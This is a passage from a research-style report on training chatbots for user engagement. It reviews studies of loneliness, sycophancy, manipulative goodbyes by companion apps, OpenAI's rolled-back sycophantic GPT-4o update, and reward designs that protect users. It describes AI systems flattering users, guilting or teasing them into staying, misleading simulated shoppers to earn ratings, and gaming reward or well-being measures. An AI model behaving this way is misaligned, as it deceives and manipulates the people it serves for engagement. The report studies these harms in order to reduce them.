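Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the gap between a user's immediate reaction and the eventual benefit matters little when the user can judge success at once, as with working code, but a great deal when people ask for help with relationships or hard decisions. Someone can enjoy scrolling through social media while knowing that it is bad for them, and an athlete can suffer through a workout and be proud of it afterwards. Companies train on immediate reactions anyway, because outcomes that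 take weeks to appear give a training algorithm very little to learn from.

A user's later judgement is also an imperfect standard, since a chatbot that has talked her out of seeing her friends may also have changed what she endorses. Two measures of behaviour can also conflict. At Chai, the reward model that produced the longest conversations gave the smallest gain in retention.

The worry about engagement training combines three claims: that a behaviour such as flattery raises engagement, that training on engagement makes a model flatter people, and that flattery harms them. Each claim needs its own evidence. Good jokes, for example, probably raise engagement without harming anyone, and a model might flatter people harmfully even if it was never trained on engagement.

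### The case for engagement

People mostly go back to things they value. If a café's customers keep returning, we assume the coffee is good without asking for proof that it has improved their lives. Retention is also harder to inflate than conversation length, because a trick has to keep working for a month rather than one evening.

Entertainment is a benefit. Many people use Chai's and Meta's characters for role-play, and an hour of that needs no more justification than an hour of television. If companies ignored what users do, someone else would have to decide what is good for users, and there is no obvious reason an annotator would know. Meta's annotators often disagreed even about which replies were engaging.

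These are good reasons to treat engagement as evidence that people value a product, but weaker reasons to maximise it. People who return to a product usually value it, yet an algorithm optimised to make people return may find replies that bring them back without giving them anything they value.

There is also direct evidence that companion chatbots can help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned online workers to fifteen minutes of one activity and measured their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

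| Fifteen minutes of | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, but the person was another online worker whom the participant had never met, which makes the result less impressive. The difference between the chatbot and YouTube is under four points, and with groups this small it is much less certain than the fall in loneliness. The team excluded about half of the people it recruited, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when it included them.

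In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes a day for a week, and De Freitas and colleagues report that it reduced loneliness consistently throughout the week. A further experiment suggested that it did this mainly by making people feel heard. This is a real benefit, and probably an important one for people who have nobody else to talk to.

The researchers fixed the length of each conversation. Their experiments show that fifteen minutes with an AI companion can make someone feel less lonely, but not whether two hours would be better or worse. Training on engagement rewards the model for the longer conversation.

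### Weeks and months of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28.

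Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial, after adjusting for their loneliness and socialising at the start. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more compulsive or otherwise problematic use. The coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), −0.05 for socialising (0 to 5), 0.10 for dependence (1 to 5) and 0.04 for problematic use.

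People chose how long to talk, so these results don't show that long conversations caused the harm. Somebody whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, would probably have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the time of year.

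The comparison between voices is more useful here because it was randomised and one version kept people talking longer. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who talked for the same length of time, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. This counts against the idea that anything that raises engagement is bad for users. However, because the comparison holds time constant, it leaves out any effect of the extra minutes the voice added. Fang and colleagues also found that the advantages of voice disappeared among heavier users.

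A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include a group that used no chatbot. It assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 90 people, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. Still, the word-game result is a reason not to assume that companions are unusually addictive.

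The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional and user-made characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and they used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Those who were still heavily engaged a year later spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being.

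The effects are small. People whose use at the follow-up was one standard deviation more intensive spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. Through that reduced contact, their well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations lower, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. An average this small could hide serious harm to a few people, or a benefit to some that offsets harm to others.

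The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, time with people and current well-being in the same follow-up survey. The chatbot may have displaced friends, or people who had lost friends may have turned to the chatbot. The analysis accounts for well-being a year earlier, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the heavy users were unhappy all along. Almost two thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey, and those who did best or worst may be among them.

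Repeated use may also change how people see a chatbot, whether or not it benefits them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had access to earlier sessions, a survey about the user, or no information about the user. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. Long-standing users' praise for a companion may therefore partly reflect familiarity.

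That trial tested a more careful chatbot than many on the market. In a pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the Google DeepMind team rewrote its instructions to prevent this. The same paper summarises a separate 2025 trial in which a relationship-seeking chatbot affected users' attachment to it. Giving the chatbot a memory made no difference to their social and emotional health.

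### Advice that takes the user's side

People generally like hearing that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots tell them so. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

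They then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply from an AI. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The table compares people who got a flattering version with those who got a critical one.

| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
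| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People also trusted the flattering version more, and many described it as objective or fair. In a third experiment, with 801 people, the effect on their judgement was about the same whether they believed the reply came from an AI or from a person.

These results are consistent with a difference between what people like at the time and what they would endorse later. A company that trained on ratings or on users' stated intentions to return would reward the version that made people less willing to repair a relationship. A user who has just fallen out with her sister might give that version a thumbs-up and later regret its advice.

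The experiments probably exaggerate the choice a company faces, though. In the real-conflict experiment, according to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most good advisers do neither. People may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered, and they might have rated a kind but honest chatbot as highly as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

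It is also unclear how many of the people discussing real conflicts had been in the wrong. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit readers had already judged the user to be at fault, so feeling more justified was a mistake by that standard. Someone discussing a real conflict might have had good reason to feel justified. The study measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so it can't show how many people later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

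Flattery is still common in at least some kinds of conversation. Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, in a May 2026 passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

A friendly style can cause problems even when nobody asks the model to agree. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had a model rewrite them in a warmer tone with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies, then tested the models on questions with known answers.

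| Questions about | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to the original error rates. When the user said that he was sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when he suggested a wrong answer. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the overall average and all four figures in the table.)

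The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one of them. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two models on the same conversations in a cold style, and their error rates were at most 3 percentage points higher than the originals' and in some cases much lower. So the warm style, rather than the additional training, seems to cause the extra errors. This matters for companion apps because a sad user with a mistaken belief about, for example, his medication might confide in one.

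However, the team trained its models on rewritten text, without rewarding engagement, and tested them on questions rather than on people. The results show that warmth can make a model less accurate, but not whether warmth keeps users talking or how often the errors hurt anyone.

### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps pressure people who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. It chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

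| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies.

The researchers next tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 people talk to a GPT-4 companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

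| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that she didn't answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says she is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
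| Says it needs her | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer, and the teaser worked best, but enjoyment wasn't the reason people stayed. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser made them more curious but didn't change how much they expected to enjoy continuing. In a sample of the continued conversations that De Freitas and colleagues read, about three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and over 40% stayed partly to be polite.

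If people act on the intentions in the last column, a company that relies on retention tests to catch bad behaviour will remove the clingy replies, because they drive people away. But it will keep the teaser, which gets the most additional messages and doesn't make people want to quit. Adding retention to the reward might therefore make a chatbot less clingy without removing its most effective way to prolong conversations.

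The experiments didn't follow anyone long enough to find out how much harm this does. The teaser took up about 82 seconds of people's time. Even if it worked every night for a year, which seems unlikely once the user recognises the trick, that would add up to about eight hours. A reply that makes someone feel guilty for going to bed could do more harm, particularly to a person who already feels responsible for the chatbot's feelings.

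### Did engagement training cause these behaviours?

None of the studies described in this section trained a model on engagement. What they do support varies:

| Behaviour | Does it raise engagement? | Does it harm users? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery (Cheng and colleagues) | People say they would come back | They become less willing to make amends, at least at first |
| Warm style (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Not tested | The model makes more errors |
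| Pressure at goodbye (De Freitas and colleagues) | Yes, for a minute or so | It annoys people, but nobody has measured lasting harm |

The heavy-use studies don't supply the missing evidence, because they examine how long people talk rather than what the chatbot does. They also can't show that talking longer made anyone worse off.

The companion-app figures show that a chatbot's behaviour is an unreliable guide to how it was trained. Of the five apps that used manipulative farewells, Chai had the fewest, although it has the best-documented history of training on continuation and retention. This doesn't rule out engagement training as a cause of such farewells, because the apps also differ in their base models, characters and hidden instructions, and some of the others may train on engagement without saying so. PolyBuzz's characters may be clingy because people wrote them that way, or because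 the base model's training data included romantic fiction.

Other studies provide better evidence about training. Meta's assistant became more cheerful when the company trained it to earn hearts, and in simulations a model learned to endorse harmful habits when users rewarded it for doing so. Training on hearts may also make a chatbot less accurate, since the warmth study linked warmth to lower accuracy, but none of these studies measured both effects in the same model.

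The closest thing to a real case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update mentioned earlier, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this reward as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and the company believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

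The new model did well in offline and A/B tests, and only some expert testers, who were not specifically looking for sycophancy, felt something was off. The company went with the test results over the testers' impressions.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down, users' choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so a good score on that measure mainly showed that the training had worked, not that the reward was a good one.

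The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided from usage and feedback that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said the new model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mistake to focusing "too much on short-term feedback" and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This seems right, if incomplete. Someone may enjoy each compliment but decide after three days of them that the chatbot's praise is worthless, and a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment.

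Of the evidence in this section, this episode comes closest to showing that training on users' reactions can make a deployed model sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about conversation length or retention, because the new reward used thumbs ratings, not whether users kept talking. OpenAI also didn't report how many people acted on the model's bad advice, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed the use of memory and added fresher data, and neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

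## Which changes to the reward protect the user?

OpenAI dealt with the sycophantic ChatGPT update by going back to the previous model, but a company that wants to keep learning from its users needs another solution. Most proposals change what the reward measures or how strongly training optimises it.

### Choosing a different signal

Pang and colleagues compared several user reactions as rewards, using 3.1 million BlenderBot replies from August 2022 to January 2023. With a method much like Chai's, they trained a classifier for each kind of reaction and used it to pick the best of 20 drafts.

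Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour. "Lead" is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| A reply gets a 1 if the user's next message | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary BlenderBot replies) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Exists at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
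| Has at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Has at least 5 words | +5 | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| Has at least 5 words and isn't negative | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| Has at least 5 words and is positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| Has at least 5 words and is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

The first label, continuation with $K = 1$, did worst. Crowdworkers liked its replies no better than the ordinary ones, and almost a quarter were controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies provoke people into answering. Each row covers only 200 replies, so the rise from 17% to 24.5% could still be chance. The gap between 24.5% for continuation and 8.5% for joy is too large to be chance, and both labels used the same logs and chatbot.

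The last column adds a little evidence about hooks. Picking the draft to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability already raised information-seeking to 43%, so the 47.5% for continuation is weak evidence. The 56% and 60% for two of the five-word labels are stronger evidence.

In the preprint, Pang and colleagues also tried to predict whether several more user messages would follow, much like Chai's label with $K = 2$. They gave up because the classifier was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chai's live tests suggest that such a label can still lengthen conversations on average.

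Rewarding joy could also reward flattery, which makes people happy too, and none of the checks measured it. The share of insincere replies was 22.5%, slightly above the 20% for ordinary BlenderBot. The woman with the bad manager may also get a lot out of a conversation without sounding joyful. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy might avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. The crowdworkers judged single replies in other people's conversations, so the study can't show how any of these signals would affect users over time.

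### A weighted sum or a floor

Companies usually combine engagement with other rewards. Let $H$ be a reply's helpfulness score and $E$ its engagement score. A weighted sum gives

$$R = H + wE$$

while a constraint counts engagement only if helpfulness reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$R = \begin{cases} H + wE & \text{if } H \ge \tau \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that a user asks whether she can freeze cooked rice, with $w = 1$ and $\tau = 0.8$.

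| Reply | Helpfulness | Engagement | Weighted sum | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers fully | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Answers vaguely and hints at a common mistake | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The vague reply scores higher under the weighted sum, but the constraint selects the full one. Any engagement weight below 0.67 would also give the full reply the higher sum here. But lowering the weight still lets the model trade helpfulness for engagement. At $w = 0.5$, giving up 0.1 of helpfulness still raises the reward if it adds more than 0.2 of engagement.

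Han and colleagues propose a constraint of this kind against premature goodbyes, but they haven't tested it. They expect a helpfulness model to score a goodbye well when the user is leaving and to score repeated goodbyes poorly. Their own training protected users less than the sum above would, because each reward model scored only its own set of messages. On the messages used for the hearts reward, no helpfulness score counted against an early goodbye.

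A constraint can fail in several ways. Above the threshold, the model can still trade helpfulness for engagement, so a reply that scores 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.9 for engagement beats one that scores 0.95 and 0.3. If the helpfulness model slightly overrates a reply, the reply may pass the threshold and receive the whole engagement bonus, so training will tend to find those errors. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a veto on harmful replies led one model to mislead people more subtly.

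The threshold is also hard to set. Scores from a helpfulness model like Meta's can only be used to compare replies to the same message, so a fixed threshold would be strict for some messages and lax for others. Requiring a reply to score at least as high as the current model's reply to the same message would probably be better.

Another option is to use a second reward only to break ties in the first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) tested this with about twenty tweets per user, scoring each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. Ranking by these scores alone hardly reduced hostility. Of the political tweets, 33% attacked the user's political opponents, compared with 34% in Twitter's engagement-based ranking. The researchers then subtracted 0.5 from the scores of hostile tweets, which moved them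 below other tweets with the same original score but not below tweets the user wanted less. This ranking had the least hostility of the four they compared and satisfied users' stated preferences as well as the ranking without the penalty.

A chatbot could use engagement in the same way, to choose between replies that are about equally helpful. The company would still have to decide how close two helpfulness scores must be to count as a tie.

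### Training less hard

A stronger KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the earlier examples, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut begging from 3% of replies to 0.6%, and harmless closing questions from 53% to 35%.

Early stopping means ending training when an independent measure, such as annotators' ratings, stops improving. It takes little extra work, but it helps only if training improves the model at first.

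Meta's character team caps reward-model win rates to limit the pressure, and uses continuation and thumbs-up signals only to help select training examples. Nie and colleagues don't report testing the same model with and without these limits, so the recovery after version 12 is weak evidence that the limits work.

Engagement can also serve as a check before release. Han and colleagues suggest scoring each new model with the hearts model and blocking any whose predicted hearts fall. They would combine this with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the hearts score mostly captures a positive tone. This check does not train the model to earn hearts. But releasing the highest-scoring of twenty candidates would still select for a high score, as with Chai's choice among submitted models. The check also blocks a model only when its score falls, so the version that kept saying goodbye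 would have passed easily. A sudden jump in the score should worry the company too.

### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

A user who rates a conversation as it ends has to guess how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two values:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

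Here $s$ is the true state of the world, $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $U$ is how well things go for her given what she then does. In the first formula, $s$ comes from her beliefs $b$, which the chatbot has shaped. In the second, it comes from a model of the world, $P$, that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her.

Suppose a user needs an 8K television, and there is a 10% chance that a particular set is 8K. The right set is worth 1 to her, the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot is honest, she buys nothing. If it makes her 90% sure that the set is 8K, she buys it and expects a value of 0.8, though the true expected value is −0.8. The chatbot is therefore rewarded for the false claim if she rates it immediately, but penalised on average if she rates it after finding out whether the set is 8K.

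Liang and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that advised simulated shoppers. When the reward came from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training, but the benefit to shoppers fell until it was negative. Stopping training early could only have limited the damage, because the benefit fell steadily. When shoppers learned whether the product met their needs before they gave a rating, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

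They then had 200 people shop with help from a newer Llama model, which they had trained with DPO on one kind of rating or the other.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
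| Regret (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the more honest model. I think these results are the best evidence for any of the remedies, because real people made the decisions and the difference was large.

The purchases were imaginary, though, and shopping is an easy case because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. Nobody can reliably simulate how another two hours with a companion app will affect the widower, so a simulated outcome for him would mostly reflect its builder's assumptions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

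### What social media feeds have tried

Social media companies have worked on a similar problem for longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. One lesson is that short tests can favour the wrong version. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than without the change. Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. A seven-day A/B test, like those for Meta's characters, could miss both reversals.

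Five of the seven platforms also asked users about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?", and trained models to predict the answers. At one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Several platforms said that at least one such model correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

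Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point survey scale, and their answers depend heavily on the wording. Asking whether a post makes you angry gives different results from asking whether it would make people angry. According to the workshop report, a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a change it already wanted.

Broad measures such as well-being rarely move by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. To detect a change that small, a company needs about 3,200 survey answers in each group, by the same standard as in the earlier calculation for one user's preferences. Meta could easily collect that many. But detecting the change separately in a vulnerable 2% of users would take about 160,000 answers in each group, unless the company knew in advance which users to ask.

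*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent experiment, used a browser extension to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for six months. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, compassionate posts or reliable news. Hostility between political parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations and well-being didn't change. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

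The commercial cost was therefore small. But people reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the two alternatives that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes, so a company that replaces engagement with a better measure can still make other outcomes worse. Feeds also choose only among existing posts, while a chatbot writes its own replies and can adapt them much more closely to the new measure.

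### Training for well-being

In August 2026, Anderson and colleagues proposed that every provider offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose this mode and a role for the chatbot: a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. Days or weeks later, the provider would ask volunteers about regret and progress towards their goals. It would start by using their answers to evaluate the model, and would use them for training only after researchers had validated the answers.

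They describe three kinds of training signal, given here from least to most resource-intensive. The first scores single replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as comforting the user without endorsing her version of events. The second uses a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole courses of conversation by whether people later regretted them.

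The proposal is argued for but not tested, and it faces serious objections, one of which is that follow-up data would be sparse and intrusive. Suppose that an app has a million users who each get 50 replies a day, and that 1% of them answer a monthly survey. Each month, the company would get 10,000 survey answers and 1.5 billion continuation labels. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for measures that may shape people's lives, and that nobody checks the results. I find this a convincing reason to use follow-up data for evaluation, but a weaker reason to train on it, because a model trained on only 10,000 answers will make many errors that PPO can exploit.

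Another objection is paternalism, because somebody has to decide what counts as well-being. To address this, they propose letting users choose the mode, see a short reason whenever the chatbot pushes back, and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

The chatbot could also learn to game the new measure. If the reward depends on users saying they have no regrets, the chatbot could earn it by persuading them that they made the right choice. It would help to ask about facts as well, such as whether a user called her sister or how much she slept, though a chatbot could influence those answers too.

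A last objection is that companies could change the product instead of the training, for example by adding break reminders or a more careful system prompt. Anderson and colleagues answer that these measures would constantly have to counteract what the model had learned to do.

### Letting users decide

Letting users choose what the chatbot optimises for helps only if they change the settings, and few people do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about hiding like counts, in which 0.72% of users turned the setting on themselves, while 35% left it on when it was the default. If a well-being mode had similar numbers, making it the default would reach almost fifty times as many people, but its use would then reflect the company's choice much more than theirs. The users who most enjoy flattery may also be the first to switch the mode off.

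If a user can delete her stored profile, she can remove some of the clues that the model could use to single her out. This would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because in the simulations by Williams and colleagues a model could also identify gameable users from what they wrote during the conversation.

Users already write to chatbots in sentences, which gives chatbots one advantage over feeds. Participants in the 2024 workshop doubted that people would write full sentences to tell a feed what they wanted, but a chatbot user can write "Stop ending every message with a question" during the conversation. RLHI, described earlier, already trains on corrections like this.

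### What companies and researchers have tested on people

| Change | Test on people |
|---|---|
| Rewarding joy instead of any reply | Crowdworkers compared single replies |
| Weighted sum of hearts, helpfulness and safety | Live test at Meta: more hearts, lower helpfulness scores, more goodbyes |
| Engagement counted only above a helpfulness threshold | None |
| Caps on win rates, and user signals only for selecting data | In live use at Meta, but with no reported comparison group |
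| Ratings after the outcome | 200 people making imaginary purchases |
| Surveys and quality scores | Live on social media feeds |
| Well-being mode | None |
| User controls | Live on social media, where few people use them |

None of these tests included both a safer reward for a companion app and a follow-up survey of how its users were doing. Chai's thirty-day experiment came close, since it randomly assigned new users to different reward models. Chai could have sent all of them a short survey on day 30, including those who had stopped using the app, because users who stayed are the most likely to say they like it.

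## What do developers' rules and the law say about engagement as a goal?

Companies are mostly free to ignore these safer rewards. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised not to pursue engagement for its own sake, but most laws on companion chatbots regulate what the chatbot tells its users and let the company choose the training reward.

### What developers have promised

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is a long description of the character Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and as a guide for people. It tells Claude not to flatter people or "foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in their interest. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds to their lives and not out of compulsion.

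Their test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude for a piece of code may be happy never to learn to write it. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the other support in their life. The test is close to asking the widower in three months what he thinks of his evenings, except that Claude has to guess his answer during the conversation.

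Anthropic has also written that it wants to avoid AIs exploiting users' emotions for engagement or revenue, whether because of training or the company's business incentives. This is a statement of intent, and the constitution doesn't specify which user signals, if any, count towards Claude's reward.

OpenAI's promises have become more specific over time. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." But it also said the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

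OpenAI rejected time spent as a goal but kept return visits as a measure. A company can honestly promise not to maximise time spent and still select for retention. Chai's no-retry reward model, for example, raised retention a lot while barely lengthening conversations. OpenAI hasn't said that it trains on return visits, but a measure that a company uses to choose which version to release can shape the product even if it is never part of a reward.

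The promise about time became more important in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month tier. Under a flat subscription, each extra message uses computing power and earns the company nothing directly. With ads at the bottom of answers, each extra message gives the company another chance to show one. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

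OpenAI also publishes detailed rules for its models' behaviour, called the *Model Spec*. The October 2025 version forbids the assistant to pursue goals of its own, such as earning revenue for OpenAI. For example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the assistant should tell her that the free plan may be enough. The list of forbidden goals is open-ended but doesn't mention engagement.

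That rule covers what the assistant pursues, not what OpenAI rewards. Meta's assistant did not need a goal of collecting hearts to learn to say "bye" too early, and a model could learn to flatter people in the same way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) comes closer to addressing the reward. It describes the same section of the rules as a commitment about the company's intentions, which are to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

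The qualifier "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since two hours with a good tutor may help the user. But it leaves OpenAI to decide which hours are beneficial, and the studies of companion apps show that this is hard to measure.

OpenAI's rules allow personalisation in ChatGPT to change defaults such as tone, but not to override higher-ranking rules. A stored profile showing that a user enjoys agreement therefore wouldn't justify misleading her. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also added a rule in October 2025 against language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users and app developers can't switch that rule off.

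Meta and Chai have published the opposite kind of aim for their social chatbots, with engagement as the result to improve.

### Promises and results

A developer's published aims are weak evidence of what its training rewards. OpenAI writes that its rules are partly a target, that training can accidentally teach behaviour that breaks them, and that they don't describe the whole training process. The sycophantic GPT-4o update showed how a signal meant to capture user satisfaction can work against a company's aims. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people, yet found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships.

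Outsiders learn little even when a company fixes a problem, as happened with the teasers that annoyed ChatGPT users in March 2026. On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". This fits the reports that the teasers had gone by the next day.

OpenAI didn't say in the announcement where the teasers came from, or whether it had changed the weights or the system prompt. In January it had labelled a different change as a system prompt update, so the lack of that label in March might mean that the weights changed. The omission might also be insignificant, since the earlier evidence pointed to the prompt.

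### The clause that California dropped

California's governor signed the state's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), on 13 October 2025. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it might cover a general assistant with memory as well as an app like Chai.

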